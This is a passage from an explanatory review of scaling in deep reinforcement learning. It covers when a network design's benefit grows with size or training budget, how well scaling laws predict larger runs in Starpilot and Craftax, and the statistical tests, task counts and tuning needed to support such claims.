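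The amount of training data can also change whether a design's benefit appears to grow with model size. Suppose design A leads design B by 5 points in a small network, after both short and long training. In a large network, it leads by 2 points after short training and 15 after long training. Increasing the network's size then shrinks A's lead by 3 points under short training but widens it by 10 under long training. In Atari 100k agents, the benefit of Soft MoE appeared only with longer training. Learning curves also cross in Craftax, a survival game.

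### Learning faster and finishing higher

A larger network can also lead early and lose that lead later. In *RN-D*, Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied robot-control actors trained with PPO. The usual actor outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve for each joint command. Theirs is a residual network with layer normalisation that divides each command's range into 41 bins and outputs a probability for each bin.

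The experiments varied the actor's width from 64 to 512 units and kept the critic fixed. Wider actors generally learned faster on both tasks. On Humanoid-v4, the largest gains came from widening the actor from 64 units to 128 or 256, while the 512-unit actor's final performance was sometimes equal to or slightly below that of narrower actors. On StackCube-v1, in which a robot arm stacks cubes, wider actors reached high success rates earlier, but their final success rates were about the same as those of narrower actors.

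It is unclear why the final results were similar. On StackCube, the cause may be the 100 per cent limit on success rates. Humanoid returns have no such limit, but Bian and colleagues kept all other settings fixed as they widened the actor, so the widest actor may have needed a different learning rate.

Suppose a wide actor's score rises quickly towards 5,000 and a narrow actor's rises slowly towards 5,200. The wide actor leads early in training but the narrow one eventually overtakes it, so their ranking depends on when training stops.

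| Training steps | Wide actor | Narrow actor | Wide actor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4,300 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| 5 million | 5,000 | 4,800 | 200 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 5,200 | −200 |

The wide actor is the better choice for someone who needs a usable robot controller after 2 million steps, but the narrow one is better if training can run for 10 million. The average score over the whole run would still be higher for the wide actor at 10 million steps, because it includes the early lead. WarpSAC's reported advantage over FlashSAC is measured with this kind of average. Similarly, the result for SimbaV2's normalisation in deep contrastive agents concerns speed, and does not show that the lead in final score grew with depth.

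The same distinction applies to design choices other than size. IQN computes its training targets from several returns sampled from its own estimated distribution. Dabney and colleagues varied the number of samples on six Atari games. Drawing more samples raised scores considerably over the first 10 million frames, but going beyond 8 made little difference over the last 10 million frames of a 200-million-frame run. They had expected the number of samples to matter most late in training.

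## Scaling laws checked against larger training runs

When the best design or network size depends on the training budget, researchers who can do only small runs need a way to predict the results of large ones. They can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the small runs and extrapolate from it to predict the best size, the best settings or the likely score of a large run. A formula can fit the small runs closely and still fail beyond them, so testing it requires carrying out the large run. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, did this in two games, with 10 and 100 times the largest compute budget used for fitting.

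### Compute as a measure of performance

Language-model researchers usually track a prediction loss, which falls smoothly as compute grows, but game scores change less smoothly. In Starpilot, a shooting game from Procgen, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, note that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20.

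They avoided the problem by measuring performance in compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any network in its family, large or small, needs to reach the same average return. If reaching a return of 20 takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOPs, every agent that scores 20 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOPs, even if its own training took ten times as much.

Across three Procgen games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a digit-labelling task, intrinsic performance I approximately followed

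I^−β = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E,

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment steps, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. Training compute C is roughly proportional to N × E, so each budget has a best balance between the two:

best N ∝ C^(1 / (1 + α_N / α_E)).

For Starpilot with networks of different widths, the exponent was 0.65 on easy levels and 0.54 on hard ones. Across all tasks, it ranged from about 0.40 to 0.80.

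Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents. They trained each network once per seed and measured its performance at many budgets during that run, although a learning-rate schedule that suits a long run may not suit a short one. According to *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, a run matches the best achievable loss only at the budget it was tuned for. Finding the best a network can do at several budgets therefore takes a separate run for each.

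Researchers also can't use intrinsic performance to predict scores that no agent has yet reached. For the most efficient agents, it equals the compute used, by definition, so it doesn't show what return they would achieve with ten times the compute.

The team also found that the best sizes for widened and deepened networks agreed much better when they measured size in operations per forward pass instead of parameters. The choice of measure also matters when comparing pooled and flattened encoders, which need almost the same number of operations but have very different parameter counts.

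### Tuning the settings first

Zheng and colleagues also measured size in operations, defining M as the FLOPs spent on each game frame during training. Training an agent on D frames therefore takes C = M × D FLOPs. They trained agents in Starpilot and Craftax with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm from 2016.

They began with the batch size and the learning rate. At seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, they tried every combination of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes. The combination with the highest score may just have had lucky seeds, so they resampled the seeds 1,000 times, recorded the best combination each time, and fitted power laws to all the recorded combinations.

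The best batch size grew as C^0.39 in Starpilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, so ten times the compute called for batches about 2.5 and 1.8 times as large. The best learning rate hardly changed. In the final fits it fell by about 5 per cent in Starpilot and 17 per cent in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. (The paper's text describes a slight rise in Craftax, perhaps because it refers to an earlier fit without the largest budgets.)

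To test these laws, the team fitted them to budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs and predicted the best settings at 10¹⁷. In Starpilot, the predicted settings gave a return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the search. In Craftax, the returns were 63.5 and 64.8. The large networks in this study therefore trained with settings chosen for their compute budget, while many enlarged agents in earlier comparisons kept the settings of smaller agents.

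### Elo ratings for single-player games

For the remaining steps, Zheng and colleagues replaced average return with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. Starpilot and Craftax have only one player, so the team simulated the matches. Every trained agent played the same 1,024 instances of the game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that match, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The team then found the ratings R that best reproduced all the win rates under the formula

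P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

and set the rating of random play to zero. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of matches.

A rating depends only on which return is higher, which removes much of the irregularity in game scores. For example, if agent A scores 10, 12, 30 and 8 on four levels and agent B scores 9, 11, 12 and 9, A wins three of the four, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 rating points. If A had scored 300 instead of 30 on the third level, its average score would have risen from 15 to 82.5, but its rating would be the same. A bonus for finishing a level therefore can't make the rating jump just because the bonus is large.

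Zheng and colleagues fitted straight lines to average return and Elo rating, with compute on a logarithmic scale. In Starpilot, the line for average return fitted the budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs well but predicted the results at 10¹⁸ poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit even the smaller budgets. The Elo lines missed the best ratings at 10¹⁸ by only 41 points in Starpilot and 45 in Craftax. They rose by 241 and 224 points respectively for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute of another should win about 80 per cent of their matches in Starpilot and 78 per cent in Craftax.

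*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, offers a reference point for such slopes. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points. If the best of ten attempts competes against one more attempt by the same agent, all eleven are equally likely to be the highest, so the set of ten wins with odds of 10 to 1, which corresponds to 400 points. Repeated attempts use compute differently from training, but the figure helps to show how large a gain of 241 points is.

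Elo ratings don't reflect the margin of victory. An agent that scores 21 wherever another scores 20 wins every match, although its advantage may have no practical value. Ratings also depend on which agents compete, so a rating of 1,100 in one study is not equivalent to 1,100 in another. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is less suitable for tasks whose reward itself has a practical meaning. Some games allow a simpler measure. In Coinrun, where an agent either gets the coin or fails, Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes fell smoothly as compute increased.

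### Fixed-compute profiles

Zheng and colleagues next looked for the best network size at each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At each budget, they trained networks of different widths but the same depth, using the predicted batch sizes and learning rates and 10 seeds per size. At a fixed budget, very small networks cannot represent a good policy, and very large ones train on too few frames. The rating therefore tends to rise with size and then fall, and this curve is called a fixed-compute profile (often an isoFLOP profile).

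To locate the peak, the team fitted a parabola to each profile, with size on a logarithmic scale. For example, if networks using 10, 32 and 100 million FLOPs per frame had ratings of 900, 940 and 920, the parabola would peak at about 38 million, a size that nobody trained. Repeating this at each budget gives a series of best sizes, and a power law fitted to them can be extrapolated.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the use of this method in language-model research and traces systematic errors to asymmetric profiles and to testing a range of sizes that is not centred on the best one.

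The best network size grew with compute C as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 2.7 times as large and train on about 3.7 times as many frames. The team then trained networks of various sizes at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, ten times the largest budget in the fit, to find which size performed best.

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted best size (FLOPs per frame) | 485 million | 27.3 million |
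| Measured best size | 369 million | 26.5 million |
| Error in size | +31% | +3% |
| Rating at the predicted size | 1,103 | 2,063 |
| Best rating | 1,111 | 2,088 |

The 31 per cent error means the predicted network was only about 14 per cent too wide, because the compute a convolutional network needs rises roughly with the square of its width. This error came with a loss of only 8 rating points, while the 3 per cent error in Craftax came with a loss of 25. Differences this small probably reflect noise more than the choice of size, since the profiles are fairly flat near their peaks.

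The exponent of 0.44 is well below the 0.54 and 0.65 that Hilton and colleagues found for Starpilot. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.44 implies a network about 8 times as large, compared with about 20 times for 0.65. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies used different algorithms and only Zheng and colleagues did a separate training run for each budget. Language-model studies have disagreed as widely, with exponents of 0.73 and 0.50, partly because of uneven tuning.

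### A hundred times the compute

Zheng and colleagues finally trained one network size in each game for 10¹⁹ FLOPs, again with 10 seeds. The Elo law predicted ratings of 1,392.5 in Starpilot and 2,266.8 in Craftax. The agents reached 1,312.3 and 2,185.9, about 80 points short in both cases. By the Elo formula, an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one in about 61 per cent of matches:

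1 / (1 + 10^(−80/400)) ≈ 0.61.

This is a good prediction for so large an extrapolation, but the error is about a third of the gain the laws predict from a tenfold increase in compute. The Craftax result looks weaker when compared with the previous budget. Its best rating rose by only 98 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than half of the predicted 224, while Starpilot gained 202 of its predicted 241. Progress in Craftax may have started to slow, or the chosen model size may have been wrong for this budget. The second explanation is hard to check because the team trained only one size.

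A test with language-model agents shows how to check whether scaling laws hold for larger training runs. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted its laws to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using up to 8 units of compute, then used them to choose how to divide 32 units when training a model with 14 billion parameters. The predicted division beat two reasonable alternatives by 4.0 and 8.4 percentage points, which shows that the prediction was useful as well as accurate.

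A close fit is weak evidence of how far a scaling law will hold. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), curves for language models explained, on average, more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data used to fit them. They predicted mathematics scores and overall averages reliably up to twice the compute, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. The particle-physics guide reports a similar problem in a toy task with a known best possible loss. As long as the loss followed a power law, the data gave no indication of where the law would stop holding.

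The large Craftax run also set a record on the benchmark, scoring 54.0 per cent against a previous best of 20.6. It used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion, so the record is evidence that more training helps, not that the network design is better.

### Two crossovers in Craftax

The Craftax laws leave out the smallest budgets, where the best size did not grow steadily with compute. When Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes, the ranking changed twice between 3 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The larger network was ahead at 10¹⁴, the smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Someone who tested only two of these three budgets could conclude that the larger network stays ahead as compute grows, that it loses its lead, or that it takes the lead, depending on which two they chose.

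| Budgets tested (FLOPs) | What the experiment would suggest |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁴ | The larger network loses its lead as compute grows |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ | The larger network needs more compute, then overtakes |
| 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ | The larger network is ahead throughout |

A third budget would not necessarily help. Testing at 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ would have missed the reversal completely.

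Zheng and colleagues think the rules of the game cause this. On most levels of Craftax, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies before it can move to the next. On the first level, the way down to the dungeon is always open but surrounded by stone. Fighting is easier to learn than finding a way in, so the agent learns to fight first. As it learns to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, it stops fighting because it no longer needs to, even though fighting still earns reward.

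The agent is then replacing one skill with another rather than adding one, so it can reuse the same capacity. A smaller network has the advantage at that point because it trains on more frames for the same compute. Extra capacity helps again later, when the agent has to combine more skills.

The agents' behaviour is consistent with this account. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, agents with either network size rarely entered the dungeon, and most progress came from better fighting. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, they had learned to enter the dungeon while avoiding fights. These measurements used 5 seeds. Zheng and colleagues call the explanation a conjecture. One could test it directly by making the agent defeat eight enemies on the first level too. If they are right, the reversal should shrink or disappear.

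They connect the pattern to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) attributed to agents generating their own training data. An agent's current behaviour determines what it experiences, so it can end up learning one thing at a time, with a series of plateaus, even when learning several things together would be better. In Craftax, the agent also gives up an earlier skill.

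A comparison of two designs could show the same kind of reversal. If one design learns to enter the dungeon at a slightly lower budget than the other, a gap between them will appear and then disappear, without any lasting difference in how they scale. A similar problem arose with the deep goal-reaching agents, whose scores jumped at particular depths.

Leaving out the early budgets made the Craftax laws more accurate, but Zheng and colleagues could tell that those budgets were unusual only because they also had results from larger ones. Hilton and colleagues had to drop at least the first 1/64 of training in most of their fits. In one experiment from the particle-physics guide, a single small network matched or beat the loss of every larger one until the training set reached about 100,000 examples. Results from smaller training sets therefore gave almost no information about which size would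 do best with more data.

### Batch sizes that depend on network size

Zheng and colleagues' laws give one batch size for each compute budget. For critics trained with TD learning, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* reports that the best batch size also depends on network size. The team varied the width of BRO's critic, the batch size and the number of updates per environment step, with at least 5 seeds per combination in the main search. They also measured TD error on experience held out from training.

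Larger batches lowered training error in small critics but could raise error on held-out data. In large critics, they usually lowered both. The team calls the problem in small critics TD-overfitting and attributes it to poor targets. A larger batch moves the critic more precisely towards its current targets, which does harm when those targets generalise badly.

To test this, they trained a second critic to match the first one's targets without influencing them. The second critic had a high held-out error at any size when the first was small, but even a fairly small second critic could match the targets well when the first was large. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them.

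The rule they fitted is

best batch size ≈ a / [σ^α · (1 + b · N^−β)],

where σ is the number of updates per step, N is the number of parameters, and a, b, α and β are constants for each task. With the constants for a task in which a humanoid crawls, and one update per step, the best batch size is about 135 for a critic with 1 million parameters and 900 for one with 10 million. With the constants for Humanoid Stand, it rises only from about 470 to 720. At eight updates per step, the best measured batch sizes differed by a factor of about 40 across network sizes.

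Using the same batch size for every network can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of a larger network. Agents needed 52 per cent more data to reach the same return when their batches were 8 to 16 times too small, and 30 per cent more when they were 8 to 16 times too large. TD-overfitting may also explain why BRO's small batches helped small critics but not the largest one.

The study predicts how much data an agent needs to reach a chosen return, so it does not have to assume that returns rise smoothly. Averaged over four tasks, the predictions were off by 10.0 per cent for the combinations of network width and updates per step used in the fit, 14.9 per cent for new combinations mostly within that range, and 18.0 per cent beyond it. The last test reached only twice the largest width and twice the highest number of updates per step in the fit, a much shorter extrapolation than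 the hundredfold one in Starpilot and Craftax.

The laws were also useful for deciding how to divide extra compute between network size and number of updates. Agents that increased only network size needed 11 per cent more data on average than agents that balanced the two according to the laws. Agents that increased only the number of updates needed 26 per cent more.

### What one law per design would add

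None of these laws shows whether one network design improves faster than another as compute grows. Zheng and colleagues used the same algorithm in both games but tested only one design in each, an Impala encoder with layer normalisation in Starpilot and a network with a memory in Craftax. The value-based study covered 17 tasks with BRO and two with SimbaV2, but did not compare the two agents.

Fitting a separate law for each design would reduce a claim of growing benefit to a comparison of two slopes. If agents of both designs competed in the same Elo league and their best ratings followed straight lines, the gap at compute C would be

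(a_A − a_B) + (d_A − d_B) · log₁₀ C,

where a is the intercept of each line and d is its gain per tenfold increase in compute. A's advantage grows only if d_A is larger than d_B.

For instance, design A might gain 240 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and design B 220, with A starting 30 points behind at 10¹⁵ FLOPs. B would do better in a small experiment, but the two would draw level at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and A would lead by 50 points at 10¹⁹. But the real Elo scaling laws were wrong by about 40 points at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 80 at 10¹⁹, so a predicted lead of 50 would not be reliable unless the errors were similar for both designs. Training both at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would show which is better at that budget.

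Separate laws would also keep baseline collapse from inflating the gap, since each design would be compared at its own best size for the budget. Settings such as learning rate and batch size would need their own laws too. In the particle-physics guide, adding extra training objectives to a network roughly doubled its best learning rate at the reference budget. It also made the best batch size grow with the data, whereas the simpler version worked about equally well across a wide range of batch sizes. Using the same settings for both versions could have put either at a disadvantage. A fitted law can also be evidence against a growing benefit. In the same guide, giving the network more detailed inputs lowered its loss at every budget but left the scaling exponent almost unchanged.

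Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, have already fitted one curve per training recipe for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Their curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B is the steepness. Two recipes can differ in how fast they improve, in how high they end up, or both. The table uses invented values, with R₀ = 0 and B = 1 for both recipes. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 4,000.

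| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | High-ceiling recipe | Lead of the high-ceiling recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |

Khatri and colleagues found that calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas a more efficient way of running generation and training side by side mainly made learning faster. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run using their best recipe, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores closely followed the prediction. These curves describe longer training of a model of fixed size, so testing most claims about network designs would require adding a term for model size.

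The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. If Zheng and colleagues ran five seeds for every combination in their tuning search, the search at 10¹⁷ FLOPs alone took 980 runs and about 10²⁰ FLOPs, as much as the ten runs at 10¹⁹ FLOPs combined. Adding a second design would double that. A smaller first step would be to compare BRO and SimbaV2 on the two humanoid tasks for which the value-based study has already fitted batch-size rules to both.

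## How to test whether a benefit grows with scale

Large runs are expensive, so it helps to decide before training which results would count for or against a benefit that grows with model size. This requires stating the claim precisely, using enough tasks and model sizes to test it, and tuning both designs equally.

### One equation for the claim

A simple model reduces the claim to a single number, c:

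score = task effect + a · design + b · log₁₀(size) + c · design · log₁₀(size) + noise.

Here "design" is 1 for the favoured network and 0 for the alternative. Size is relative to the default scale, so its logarithm is 0 at the default and 1 at ten times the default. The task effect allows for some tasks being easier than others. The alternative gains b points for each tenfold increase in size, the favoured design gains b + c, and the gap between them is

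D(size) = a + c · log₁₀(size).

For example, if a = 40 and c = 25, the favoured design leads by 40 points at the default scale, 65 at ten times that scale and 90 at a hundred times.

Reporting b along with c shows whether the gap widens because the baseline gets worse. If b is −100 and c is 110, the gap widens by 110 points per tenfold increase in model size, but 100 of those points come from the baseline's decline and only 10 from the favoured design's improvement.

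The value of c differs between tasks, so a general claim that the benefit grows with scale means that the average c over the tasks of interest is positive. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect even the sign of c to differ between tasks. Wang treats a task as a long list of components, ordered by importance, and studies how quickly a network learns an unbroken run from the top of the list. In the simplest case, the error falls with resources N as N^(−ρ(q − 1)), where ρ describes how fast that run grows and q how fast importance declines. With q = 1.6, the error falls as N^(−0.36) when ρ is 0.6 and as N^(−0.15) when ρ is 0.25. If design A has the higher ρ on one task and design B has the higher ρ on another, c has opposite signs on the two tasks, and its average can be near zero even though it is not near zero on either. The model is idealised, and Wang proposes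 experiments to test it in trained networks.

### Why error bars at each size do not test it

Papers usually plot both designs at each size with error bars, and readers check whether the bars overlap. Overlap is weak evidence about c, the change in the gap, which combines four scores. In the invented results below, each score has a standard error of 10, so its 95 per cent bar extends about 20 points each way, while c has a standard error of 20.

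| Error bars | A and B when small | A and B when large | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap at both sizes | 500 and 535 | 600 and 565 | +70 ± 39 |
| Separate at both sizes | 560 and 510 | 655 and 600 | +5 ± 39 |
| Overlap when small, separate when large | 520 and 500 | 645 and 600 | +25 ± 39 |

Only the results with overlapping bars at both sizes show a clear change. The last pattern is the most misleading because a benefit seems to appear with scale, even though the data are compatible with no change.

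*the difference* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes this mistake: the difference between a statistically significant result and a non-significant one need not itself be significant. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that this can hold even when the p-values are far apart. P-values of 0.005 and 0.2, usually read as strong evidence and no evidence, correspond to effects 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If two identical experiments gave these results, the effects would differ by 1.53 times the standard error of each. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the difference is only about 1.1 of its own standard errors from zero.

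The mistake is common in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed such an effect. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested females and males separately and mistook a difference in p-values for a difference between the sexes. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who needed to test an interaction did so only 29 per cent of the time. In deep RL, Ma, Trumpp, Wu, Korniak and their respective colleagues all discuss how a design's lead changes with size or depth without reporting a test of the change.

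### Why more seeds cannot replace more tasks

Two kinds of variation affect the average c. Its true value varies between tasks, with a spread τ, and each measured value contains noise from the seeds. If ω is that noise with one run of each design at each size, then n seeds and T tasks give

variance of the average = (τ² + ω²/n) / T.

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding seeds shrinks only the second. Suppose τ is 40 points and scores have a standard deviation of 50 points between seeds. Combining four scores doubles that standard deviation, so ω is 100. With two model sizes, the standard errors are as follows.

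| Tasks | Seeds | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 36 |
| 2 | 100 | 800 | 29 |
| 20 | 1 | 80 | 24 |
| 20 | 10 | 800 | 11 |

Testing on twenty tasks with one seed each gives a more precise average than testing on two tasks with a hundred seeds each, and it takes a tenth as many runs.

Researchers don't know τ in practice, so they have to estimate the spread from the tasks they ran. Let s be the standard deviation of the measured interactions across tasks, which already includes seed noise. The 95 per cent interval extends t · s/√T on each side of the average, where the multiplier t accounts for the error in estimating s.

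| Tasks | Multiplier t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47s |

Suppose the gap grows by 60 points on one task and 20 on another. The average increase is 40 and the standard deviation s is about 28, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −214 to 294. With twenty tasks and the same average and spread, it would run from 27 to 53. With two tasks that both show an increase, the interval is entirely above zero only if the larger increase is within about 17 per cent of the smaller.

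Counting the tasks on which the benefit grows or shrinks leads to a similar conclusion, without assuming that the interactions follow a bell curve. If growth and shrinkage were equally likely on each task, two tasks would agree half the time by chance. The probability that all tasks agree by chance falls below 5 per cent only with six or more tasks (for six, it is 2/64, or about 3 per cent). With 20 tasks, 15 in the same direction are enough to meet the same 5 per cent threshold.

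Both calculations treat tasks as independent, which is optimistic for a benchmark with several tasks for the same robot. Four dog tasks may all benefit from the same improvement, so they provide less evidence than four tasks with different bodies.

### What the standard intervals cover

Current practice in deep RL was shaped largely by a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which introduced the IQM and the stratified bootstrap to a field that mostly compared single averages or medians. To show how easily noise can be mistaken for progress, they compared two sets of runs of the same Atari 100k agent after inflating the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. With medians, it took 25 runs per game to establish a 25 per cent improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10 per cent one. Without any inflation, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20 per cent.

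They also estimated the probability that a newly proposed agent would beat an older one on a randomly chosen Procgen game. For several published improvements, it was only 50 to 70 per cent.

A change in the gap between two designs is harder to detect than the gap itself. If the gap is 40 points and grows by 20 at a larger model size, measuring the growth takes eight times as many runs of each design at each size than measuring the original gap with the same relative precision. That is sixteen times as many runs in total, because the designs must be tested at two sizes instead of one.

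The stratified bootstrap redraws runs within each task but keeps the list of tasks fixed, so its intervals cover only the variation from new seeds on the same games. To cover new games as well, the bootstrap would also have to redraw tasks, keeping all the scores from a task together. This requires many tasks. If there were only two, with interactions of 60 and 20, the redrawn average could only be 20, 40 or 60. The interval would run from 20 to 60, which excludes zero and would wrongly make growth look certain.

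The IQM can discard different tasks for each design and size, so a value of c calculated from four IQMs may partly reflect which tasks were kept. Calculating c for each task first and then averaging avoids this.

Researchers can treat the tasks as fixed when they care only about those tasks, as a company might if it has one robot and two jobs for it. In the two-task example, 100 seeds would give a fixed-task interval from 26 to 54, which is good evidence that the benefit grows on those two tasks but no evidence about others. A full set of Atari games can also be treated as fixed if the claim is about Atari.

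*Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation with robot hands, states this restriction explicitly. It tests each trained policy on 100 episodes per task and calculates the standard error of the average success rate as

(1/T) · √(Σ p_t(1 − p_t) / 100),

where p_t is the success rate on task t. Success rates of 0.5 and 0.8 on two tasks give about 0.03. The formula contains no term for variation between tasks or between training runs, so it covers only these policies on these tasks.

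Some seeds are still needed to reveal unstable training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, ran 20 seeds on each of 8 environments. On average, the half-width of the 95 per cent interval fell from about 90 per cent of the mean score with 2 seeds to 40 per cent with 3 and 22 per cent with 5. More seeds helped little on most tasks. A study with five seeds per task should therefore usually use additional runs for new tasks.

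### How many sizes, and how to space them

A straight line fits any two points exactly, so results at two model sizes cannot show whether the trend is straight. Suppose the gap is 20 points at the default size and 50 at ten times that size. With size on a log scale, a line through these points predicts a gap of 80 at a hundred times the default. But if the gap is 60 at about three times the default, it has already peaked, and the prediction is probably far too high.

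A third size is the minimum for detecting such a curve. With three evenly spaced sizes on a logarithmic scale, the curvature is

D(small) − 2 · D(middle) + D(large).

With three sizes, the standard error of the estimated bend is about 1.7 times that of the change from small to large. A test with three sizes can therefore detect a strong bend but will often miss a mild one. It can also miss a sudden jump, such as those in the deep goal-reaching agents.

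The sizes should be far apart, since a wide range makes a given slope easier to distinguish from noise. They should also vary one thing at a time. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show what goes wrong when two things grow in step. A common formula for a language model's loss is

L = A · N^−α + B · D^−β + E,

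where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. If every model trains on k times as many tokens as it has parameters, and the two exponents are equal, the formula becomes

L = (A + B · k^−α) · N^−α + E.

The data then determine only the sum in brackets, so many pairs of A and B fit equally well but give different predictions for any other ratio. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs that broke this link predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 per cent of comparisons.

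The same problem arises in RL if larger agents always train for proportionally more steps. A benefit that appears to grow with network size could then be growing with the amount of training data instead. A few extra runs that train a small network for longer and a large network for less time would help separate the two effects.

### How much tuning is enough?

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning is needed to estimate a scaling law. They trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, choosing the learning rate, batch size and five other settings at random. They then used the best result at each combination of size and training length to predict the loss of larger models. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. A law emerged with 64 configurations and was accurate with 256.

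Small models needed the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random trials would find at least one such configuration about 28 per cent of the time in the small model and 73 per cent in the large one. Using the same inadequate search at every size makes small models look worse than they are. If one design is more sensitive to its settings than another, the search also distorts the gap between the designs by a different amount at each size.

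The team then compared two transformer designs, Pre-Norm, which normalises before the residual addition, and Post-Norm, which normalises after it. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-Norm scaled better over this range. Ma and colleagues reported a similar trend for their pre-layer shortcuts in RL, but based on only two tasks and two model sizes.

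The searches were not equal, though. Because Post-Norm was harder to tune, Lourie and colleagues tried about 512 configurations of it at each of the smaller sizes, compared with 128 for Pre-Norm. At the largest size, where the comparison mattered most, they tried 128 of each. Dropping Post-Norm's extra tuning there may have exaggerated Pre-Norm's growing advantage, and the team says that Post-Norm's law could benefit from more tuning.

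Gundlach and colleagues met the same difficulty when they measured progress in language models. They could hardly scale a transformer trained with SGD, a simple optimiser, at batch sizes above 128. Researchers long considered SGD worse than Adam for transformers, but another team later found that the difference was very small with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might also shrink the gap they measured between transformers and LSTMs.

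Several of these findings may not carry over to deep RL. The larger language models were less sensitive to their settings, but many large RL networks collapse under settings that suit small ones, so large agents may need at least as much tuning as small ones. RL agents also generate their own training data, so changing the learning rate can affect both the data an agent collects and how it learns from that data.

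A search that tries many settings once each tends to pick a lucky run. Suppose all settings are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 50 points between seeds. The best of 4 runs will then score about 50 points above the true average on average, and the best of 256 about 140 above it, so a design with more trials would appear better even if it weren't. Researchers should therefore give both designs the same number of trials at each size, and rerun the winning settings with new seeds before comparing scores.

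### Predicting a larger run

Errors in a fitted law grow quickly beyond the tested range. Take three evenly spaced sizes, at 1, about 3 and 10 times the default, and extend a straight line to about 30 times. The predicted gap is

D(30×) = −0.67 · D(1×) + 0.33 · D(3×) + 1.33 · D(10×).

An error of 10 points at the largest tested size shifts the prediction by 13, while the same error at the middle size shifts it by 3. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues recommend measuring more carefully at the ends of the range.

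Suppose the three gaps are 20, 35 and 50, each with an independent standard error of 8. The line predicts a gap of 65 at 30 times the default, with a 95 per cent range of 36 to 94 after allowing for noise in both the line and the new measurement. If the gap were constant, the best estimate would be 35, with a range of 17 to 53. A new measurement of 70 would therefore favour growth, but 45 would be consistent with either growth or a constant gap. Calculating both ranges in advance shows whether the large run would be precise enough to be worth doing.

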